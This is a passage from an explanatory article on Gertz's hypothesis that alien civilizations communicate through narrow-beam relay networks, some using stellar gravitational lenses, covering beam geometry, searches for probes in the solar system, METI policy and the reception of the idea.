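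Turyshev (2024) explains how the lens works in *Search for gravitationally lensed interstellar transmissions*. A ray that passes a star at a distance b from its center bends by an angle 2r/b, where r depends on the star's mass and is about 3 kilometers for the Sun. Rays that pass at the same distance on all sides meet b²/(2r) behind the star. Rays that pass farther out bend less and meet farther away, so the Sun has a focal line rather than a single focus. The line starts where rays that just graze the Sun meet. From a spacecraft on that line, the distant transmitter appears as a thin ring of light around the Sun.

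The Sun would ideally brighten one-micron infrared light about 10¹¹ times exactly on the line, according to the formula in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2026). But the brightest spot is only centimeters wide. Hippke (2020), in *Interstellar communication network. II. Deep space nodes with gravitational lensing*, puts the gain for a one-meter receiver at about four billion.

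By his formulas, a one-kilowatt laser 3.3 light years away would deliver about one photon per second to a one-meter receiver directly, and nearly four billion per second through the lens, enough for a gigabit per second. Without the lens, both mirrors would have to be about 250 meters wide to match that rate. The 100 kilograms of uranium in Gertz and Marcy's example could power this laser for about 260,000 years if none of the energy were wasted. Hippke roughly estimates that replacing a single node at a lens would take at least 10,000 plain relays, one every few light-hours.

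Only one end of each link needs a lens. Hippke rejects the "radio bridge" that would use both the Sun and Alpha Centauri as lenses, which is the source of the 10^16 gain that Gillon cited. The hot gas around the Sun spoils the focus at radio wavelengths, so the lens works well only at wavelengths shorter than about a tenth of a millimeter.

Gertz and Marcy worry mainly about keeping the spacecraft in place. The focal region is only a few meters wide, and the pull of the planets moves the Sun by about a million kilometers over several years. They point out that a spacecraft following this motion would have to travel billions of kilometers over thousands of years. But the fuel it needs depends on how much it must change its velocity, not on how far it travels. Kerby and Wright (2021), in *Stellar Gravitational Lens Engineering for Interstellar Communication and Artifact SETI*, calculate that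 resisting the Sun's gravity and following its wobble would take a change in velocity of only about 8 meters per second each year, most of it because of Jupiter.

An ion engine could keep this up for about 4,300 years if half the spacecraft's initial mass were propellant. A fusion rocket might last 39,000 years, and an antimatter rocket about 260,000 (the paper prints ten times that, apparently by mistake). So Gertz and Marcy overstate the difficulty for the first few thousand years. But the difficulty is real over the millions of years Gertz wants his network to last, because somebody would have to keep refueling or replacing the nodes. Kerby and Wright suggest choosing stars without giant planets, which would save most of the fuel.

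Estimates of how precisely the spacecraft must hold its position vary widely. Hippke says it must stay within about 10 centimeters of the right position, which he thinks is feasible with 2020 technology. Kerby and Wright note that the Sun is slightly flattened, which smears the focus over about 500 meters. An accuracy of 100 meters would then be enough, but the gain would be lower than for a perfect lens.

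Gertz and Marcy also worry about the glare of the Sun's outer atmosphere. Hippke would block most of it with a mask, filter out colors other than the signal's, and move the node farther away, since the glare falls about tenfold between 1,000 and 2,000 Earth-Sun distances. A node that far out is poorly placed to study planets, so his design adds a second probe close to the star. With one-meter mirrors and a kilowatt of power, this probe could send its node less than a megabit per second, a thousandth of what the lens can carry. The probe would do better to transmit directly to a lens node in a neighboring system.

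Double stars make poor lenses. At Alpha Centauri, a node would need to change its velocity by about 400 meters per second each year. Alpha Centauri could still be part of the network, because the node at the Sun's end could do the focusing.

On balance, Hippke's design looks better than the chain of repeaters because it needs far less power and only a few spacecraft per star, instead of hundreds between each pair of stars. With either design, someone must first deliver the equipment, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that this takes a serious capacity for interstellar travel.

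### Would a beam fall on the Earth?

The calculations in this part are not Gertz's. A beam with a full opening angle θ covers θ²/16 of the sky, so this is the chance that a randomly aimed beam includes the Earth. If each of the galaxy's 2 × 10¹¹ stars has one node with one beam, the average number of beams falling on the Earth at any moment is 2 × 10¹¹ × θ²/16.

For one-meter mirrors and visible light of 500 nanometers, θ is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ radians by Gertz and Marcy's formula, which gives about 0.001 beams. For 100-meter radio dishes transmitting at a wavelength of 3 centimeters, θ is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ radians, which gives about 450 beams. If the beams are twice as wide, as the correction to their formula implies, the counts rise to 0.005 and 1,800.

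The premise holds comfortably with lasers. Even with ten links per node, the Earth would lie in only 0.01 to 0.05 beams on average. Chains of repeaters would multiply the number of beams by hundreds, but all the beams in a chain point along the same line, so from far away we would be inside nearly all of them or none. Gertz notes that dust would also dim a laser to invisibility within 1,000 light years along most lines of sight, and only about ten million of the galaxy's stars are that close.

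Forgan (2014), in *Can Collimated Extraterrestrial Signals be Intercepted?*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. He placed up to 10,000 civilizations in a ring around the galaxy's center, had half of them each aim a beam at one other civilization, and counted how often a third lay in a beam's path. With 10,000 civilizations, each intercepted fewer than one beam at a time on average unless the beams were wider than about 0.08 radians, or nearly five degrees. That is hundreds of times wider than the radio beams above, but a network with a node at every star would have 40 million times as many beams as Forgan's 5,000.

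If the network uses radio, narrow beams alone can't explain the silence, because hundreds of them would be reaching us now. Gertz also needs his other argument, that distant signals are too faint. Nearly all of the 450 beams would come from thousands of light years away, with an average of about 0.02 coming from within 1,000 light years. A signal just strong enough for a 100-meter dish to detect at 5 light years would be 25 million times weaker at 25,000 light years. A 500-meter dish collects 25 times as much of the signal as a 100-meter dish, so the signal would still be a million times too weak to detect.

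This works only if every radio link is short. Kerby and Wright mention that the network could be sparser, with nodes at a few well-chosen stars transmitting across thousands of light years. A radio signal strong enough to be read 10,000 light years away would be only about six times weaker at 25,000. If the network had many such links, we could expect to be inside some of the beams and to have telescopes good enough to detect them.

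The calculations also leave out beams aimed at our own solar system, which are not random. A visible laser beam from a one-meter mirror at Alpha Centauri would be only about a tenth to a fifth of the Earth-Sun distance wide when it arrived, so it could reach a node in the outer solar system and miss the Earth. For a node on the Sun's focal line, the sender would aim at the Sun. Hippke (2021), in *Interstellar communication network. III. Locating deep space nodes*, expects that beam to be only a few times as wide as the Sun, with practically no light reaching the Earth.

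Sending through a lens is easier to detect. Turyshev calculates that a one-micron beam from a one-meter transmitter, focused by a star 33 light years away, would arrive with a bright core about 3 kilometers wide inside a much fainter beam about eight times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance. He thinks existing technology could detect such signals from nearby stars. A radio beam from a 100-meter dish at Alpha Centauri would be at least 50 times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance when it arrived. If aimed at a probe near the Sun, it would also cover the Earth, where anyone with a dish as good as the probe's could pick it up.

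## What to look for, and how the idea has been received

If the hypothesis is right, searchers can ignore nearly every star in the galaxy and should look much harder at our own solar system. Astronomers have begun some of the searches that follow from the hypothesis, though mostly for other reasons.

### The nearest stars

In 2018, Gertz put the limit for useful searches at about 35 to 50 light years, because a reply to our leaked transmissions could not yet have reached us from farther away. In his 2021 paper on deliberate signals, he recommended routinely observing the roughly 750 stars within 35 light years, out of the galaxy's 200 billion. He calls this the "I Love Lucy" exception, after the American television comedy.

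He adds that the radius might be "a bit" larger if aliens noticed something earlier than our television broadcasts, such as city lights or the rise in carbon dioxide when industry began. But if that rise was noticeable from around 1800, the radius would be about 110 light years, and the list would grow to more than 20,000 stars.

The limit also assumes that aliens can detect our leakage. But when Gertz criticizes METI in *Strategies for the Detection of ET Probes Within Our Own Solar System* (Gertz, 2021), he says the leakage would fade into noise before it reached even nearby stars, unless the listeners had gigantic receivers and observed for a long time. And the limit applies only to replies. Oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a sign of life for far longer than we have had radio, so a civilization that sent signals to planets with life could have started long ago, from any distance.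 The limit therefore depends on Gertz's case against beacons.

Gertz thinks astronomers should still search distant stars for signals from civilizations powerful enough to signal from another galaxy, and for unintentional signs of technology, such as waste heat from huge structures built around a star.

### A bright signal from an unknown direction

A signal from a probe in our solar system would be strong but could come from any direction, so Gertz wants searchers to trade sensitivity for a wide field of view. At ten minutes per pointing, the giant Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico, which has since collapsed, would have needed about 380 years to cover an area equal to the whole sky. The Allen Telescope Array, 42 small dishes in northern California, could cover the three quarters of the sky it can see in about two years. It is far less sensitive, but ten of its dishes can pick up Voyager's 23-watt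 transmitter from 106 times the Earth-Sun distance.

Gertz considers a search schedule like ten minutes every two years hopeless for finding beacons. It makes sense for finding probes because he expects a probe that has decided to contact us to keep transmitting.

If the probe is silent, we would have to see it or detect its heat. Gertz suggests several places to look:

- **Close to the Sun.** A probe there would have plenty of power, and its neighbors could reach it by aiming at the center of the star with a beam wide enough to cover its whole orbit.
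- **Among the asteroids.** These offer raw materials and little geological activity. Gertz would search the catalogs for objects with unusual heat, brightness or motion, and would pay special attention to the metal-rich asteroid Psyche.
- **On the Moon.** Volunteers could look for oddities in the photographs that NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has taken since 2009.
- **In orbit around the Earth.** We might have mistaken a probe for debris or for another country's spy satellite.

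He also proposes a check that would take little effort, on old, unexplained radio signals that nobody detected again, such as the "Wow!" signal of 1977. Astronomers searched the same point among the stars again, but a probe would have moved. They could work out whether an asteroid was in the telescope's view when the signal arrived and, if so, observe it where it is now.

The argument for orbits close to the Sun has a problem that Gertz doesn't mention. By his figures, a ten-meter laser at Alpha Centauri would light up a circle about 2 million kilometers wide, which is not much wider than the Sun. To cover an orbit a tenth as wide as the Earth's, the laser would have to be less than a meter wide, and the probe would receive about 200 times less light. The sender would do better to track the probe and aim at it.

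Gertz admits that asteroid catalogs are a crude way to search for probes. Astronomers' estimates of asteroid sizes are so uncertain that a probe's waste heat would have to be hundreds of megawatts to stand out.

### What the searches have ruled out

'Oumuamua gave astronomers their first chance to check a visitor from another star. Gertz reports that they used the Allen array and the 100-meter Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia to search for narrowband signals, which occupy a much smaller range of frequencies than those from any known natural source, and found none. The Green Bank search, by the privately funded Breakthrough Listen program, could have detected a transmitter of only 0.08 watts. This rules out a radio transmitter sending to us on the observed frequencies during the search, but not a laser, a beam pointed elsewhere or a dead spacecraft.

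The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb had argued that 'Oumuamua might be a discarded solar sail, a thin sheet that sunlight pushes. Gertz thinks it was probably a rock. 'Oumuamua did not come from any nearby star and is not heading for one. Its path was steeply tilted to the plane of the planets, which is a poor route for observing them. It followed the course set by gravity to within 0.1 percent. At its cruising speed of 26 kilometers per second, it would take almost 50,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri. Gertz would still like astronomers to search the region around the Sun in case it left something behind.

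Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) have since used the Allen array to listen for radio signals from 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object (*A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*).

Other searches have looked for relays that use the Sun's gravity as a lens. Gillon, Burdanov and Wright (2021), in *Search for an alien communication from the Solar System*, chose Wolf 359, a red dwarf 7.9 light years away, because it lies only 0.2 degrees from the plane of the Earth's orbit. A relay sending to that star would sit on the opposite side of the Sun and aim its lasers just past the Sun's edge. Once a year, the Earth passes between the relay's position and the Sun and should cross one of the beams. Gertz had thought this method would not work because no nearby star lies exactly in that plane, but Wolf 359 is close enough.

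They imagined a ring of 152 one-watt lasers, about 665 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. In September 2015, they watched the predicted position all night with a 60-centimeter telescope in Chile that could have detected a source about 25 times fainter than one of these lasers. They found nothing. They tried again in 2018 with a one-meter telescope. A tracking fault forced them to discard most of the images, but the rest covered the predicted crossing and also showed nothing.

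This excludes a relay of roughly that design sending visible light to Wolf 359 on those two nights. As Gillon and colleagues point out, there may be no link to that star, the transmitter may have been off, or it may switch off any beam that would hit the Earth. The transmitter may instead use ultraviolet light, which would suit this link better because Wolf 359 emits little of it.

Marcy and colleagues looked for laser light from the points in the sky opposite Proxima and Alpha Centauri, where relays serving those stars would be. Over six months, they took 88,000 quarter-second exposures for one star and 47,000 for the other, or about six and three hours of observation. They would have seen a 100-watt laser with a one-meter transmitter at the start of the focal line, but only if its beam hit Earth. That might happen if the relay were communicating with a probe near us.

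Tusay, Huston and colleagues searched the focal region for Alpha Centauri in the L and S radio bands, about 1 to 4 gigahertz, and found nothing, according to *SETI in 2022* (2024). The Sun cannot focus waves that long, so the search tested for signals from a relay to the inner solar system, not for the relay's link to Alpha Centauri.

These results are at most weak evidence against the version of the network that Gertz and Marcy favor, which does not use gravitational lenses. Its transmitters would not have to be in the focal regions, and a large probe could transmit from almost anywhere in the solar system.

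A newer survey covers more of the sky. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, are using the Allen array to follow the point directly opposite the Sun. Their main reason is that aliens in that direction would see the Earth cross the Sun's face, which might be an obvious moment to signal us, but the survey could also detect probes. Gertz had recommended looking away from the Sun to try to overhear signals sent to a probe on an asteroid or planet.

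Pilot observations on three nights in 2023 detected nothing between 1 and 2.4 gigahertz, down to a limit of 115 to 936 janskys (the unit radio astronomers use for signal strength). For a signal that filled one of the survey's 1.9-hertz channels, that limit corresponds to a transmitter of roughly 1 to 5 watts, radiating in all directions from as far away as the Sun. The full survey should take about four years.

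### How much remains unsearched

In *Technosignatures in the Solar System*, Lazio (2026) tried to disprove the claim that alien technology is present in our solar system today, and concluded that he could not. One reason is that spacecraft have photographed most solid surfaces only coarsely. The table gives the approximate size of the smallest details in the best images.

| Body | Smallest detail |
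|---|---|
| Moon | 0.5 m for part of the surface, 100 m for all of it |
| Mars | 1 m for about 1 percent of the surface, 100 m for all of it |
| Venus | 120 to 300 m |
| Mercury | 250 m |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 500 m |
| Iapetus, a moon of Saturn | up to 1 km |
| Triton, a moon of Neptune | 3 km, for a third of the surface |
| Moons of Uranus | 10 km or more, for part of their surfaces |

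Even good photographs take a lot of checking. Covering the Moon at half a meter per pixel would take about 145 trillion pixels, so Lazio expects software to do most of the checking. (He gives half that number, apparently by mistake.)

The problem with free-flying probes is recognizing them once we have seen them. Lazio imagines a shiny probe about a kilometer wide near Jupiter's distance from the Sun. Telescopes could detect it easily, but it would look like one more asteroid in a catalog that the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory should expand to more than a million. Astronomers have mistaken our own spacecraft for asteroids. They listed 2020 SO as an asteroid until they noticed its slow orbit and took its spectrum, which matched that of an old rocket stage. Radar showed another "asteroid", 2001 DO47, changing course, and it turned out to be NASA's Wind spacecraft. Astronomers identified both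 objects because they moved unusually, which supports Gertz's plan to look for oddities in the catalogs.

Eavesdropping is less promising. According to Lazio, the beam from a probe with a dish like Voyager's would cover about 0.002 percent of the sky at any moment. A laser beam would be at least ten thousand times less likely to hit us, and it would sweep past in seconds.

To catch something that brief, a telescope has to watch a large part of the sky continuously. LaserSETI, a SETI Institute project, uses small cameras with a grating over the lens. The grating spreads an ordinary flash into a streak of colors, while a laser, which has only one color, leaves two sharp dots. LaserSETI's *Is the Galaxy Already Connected?* describes the cameras as a global network that watches the entire sky all the time. That seems to be a goal not yet reached, since Sheikh and colleagues wrote in November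 2026 that no such program exists yet.

If LaserSETI detects nothing, that will be only weak evidence against Gertz's relays, because on his account their beams nearly always miss us. The cameras are better suited to detecting a probe that is deliberately signaling Earth.

### Messages and treaties

Gertz would ban messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) at other stars. He argues that the first civilization we meet is almost certain to be much older than ours, and that we know nothing about its intentions. He also complains that people who send these messages make no plans to listen for an answer. In 1974, Frank Drake used the Arecibo telescope to send a message to M13, a star cluster about 22,000 light years away, so any reply would take about 44,000 years to reach us from the time the message was sent.

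Gertz would allow messages to targets within our solar system. A probe here would already know about us, and a reply from as far away as Pluto could arrive overnight. The senders would have to keep the power low, avoid times when a nearby star or the plane of the Milky Way lay behind the target, and have a receiver ready. The United Nations would approve the text. He concedes that this carries some risk, because a probe that learned we had found it might attack in self-defense.

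Gertz and Marcy want governments to decide in advance, in international treaties, how to respond to a probe. They also want small, portable telescopes and radio receivers kept ready around the world. They calculate that a laser aimed at us from as far away as Mercury might light up a patch of the Earth only 95 kilometers wide. Within the patch, it would be by far the brightest point in the night sky, but nobody outside would see it, so observers would have to get their instruments there quickly.

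### Reception

The 2017 paper seems to have drawn little response. Gertz cites it in several of his later papers, but other researchers who mention his work tend to cite his other papers. Gillon and colleagues list two of Gertz's later papers among those that took up Gillon's proposal to search the focal regions. Lazio cites only the 2016 paper on probes, as one example of continuing interest in an idea he traces to Bracewell. Neither discusses Gertz's explanation of the Great Silence.

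Gertz has ties to other SETI researchers. In their 2022 paper, he and Marcy thank several for suggestions, including Hippke and Andrew Siemion, who works on both Allen array surveys. Their help does not imply that they agree with the paper, and Hippke says a question from John Learned about a galactic internet partly motivated his own work on networks.

The Space Review published a critical review of Gertz's 2025 book that October. The reviewer found it odd that Gertz attacks radio searches but praises Breakthrough Listen, which conducts them. He also caught a large error in Gertz's figure for worldwide spending on space science, $70 billion a year. NASA, by far the biggest spender, spent little more than $7 billion on it in 2025.

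The sharpest criticism is of Gertz's suggestion that some asteroids might be large alien transmitters, which the reviewer compares to a B-grade science fiction movie. Astronomers have taken the spectra of thousands of asteroids, and the few that looked artificial were our own rocket stages. This is fair evidence that disguised probes are not common among those checked. It is weaker evidence about the rest, and Lazio expects that astronomers will never take spectra of the vast majority of small bodies.

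The reviewer instead proposes funding planetary defense, the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. That search would produce much of the data Gertz wants, and it would be worth doing even if there are no probes.

In January 2026, the SETI Institute published an article by one of its astronomers, Franck Marchis, that presents an idea much like Gertz's. Marchis suggests that the galaxy may be "whispering on a private network", with lasers that have never pointed our way, and says this theory is gaining traction. But he builds on the work of Claudio Maccone, an Italian physicist who spent decades studying the Sun as a gravitational lens, and recommends Hippke's work on the design of the network. He does not mention Gertz, even though Gertz once chaired the institute's board. The article also promotes LaserSETI, so it is better evidence of interest in laser networks than of support for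 the nodes hypothesis.

Interest in alien objects near the Earth has grown too, though Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, write that the subject has received relatively little formal scientific interest. Villarroel's group has searched photographs taken before 1957, when there were no human satellites, for glints from objects orbiting the Earth. *SETI in 2022* calls the candidates "ambiguous but intriguing". Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, argue for searching the surfaces of rocky planets and moons for traces of construction.

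Jacob Haqq-Misra, who studies possible signs of alien technology, told The Planetary Report that researchers can now discuss such searches without being associated with pop culture. The magazine adds that some scientists still doubt whether an artifact would survive long enough for us to find it.
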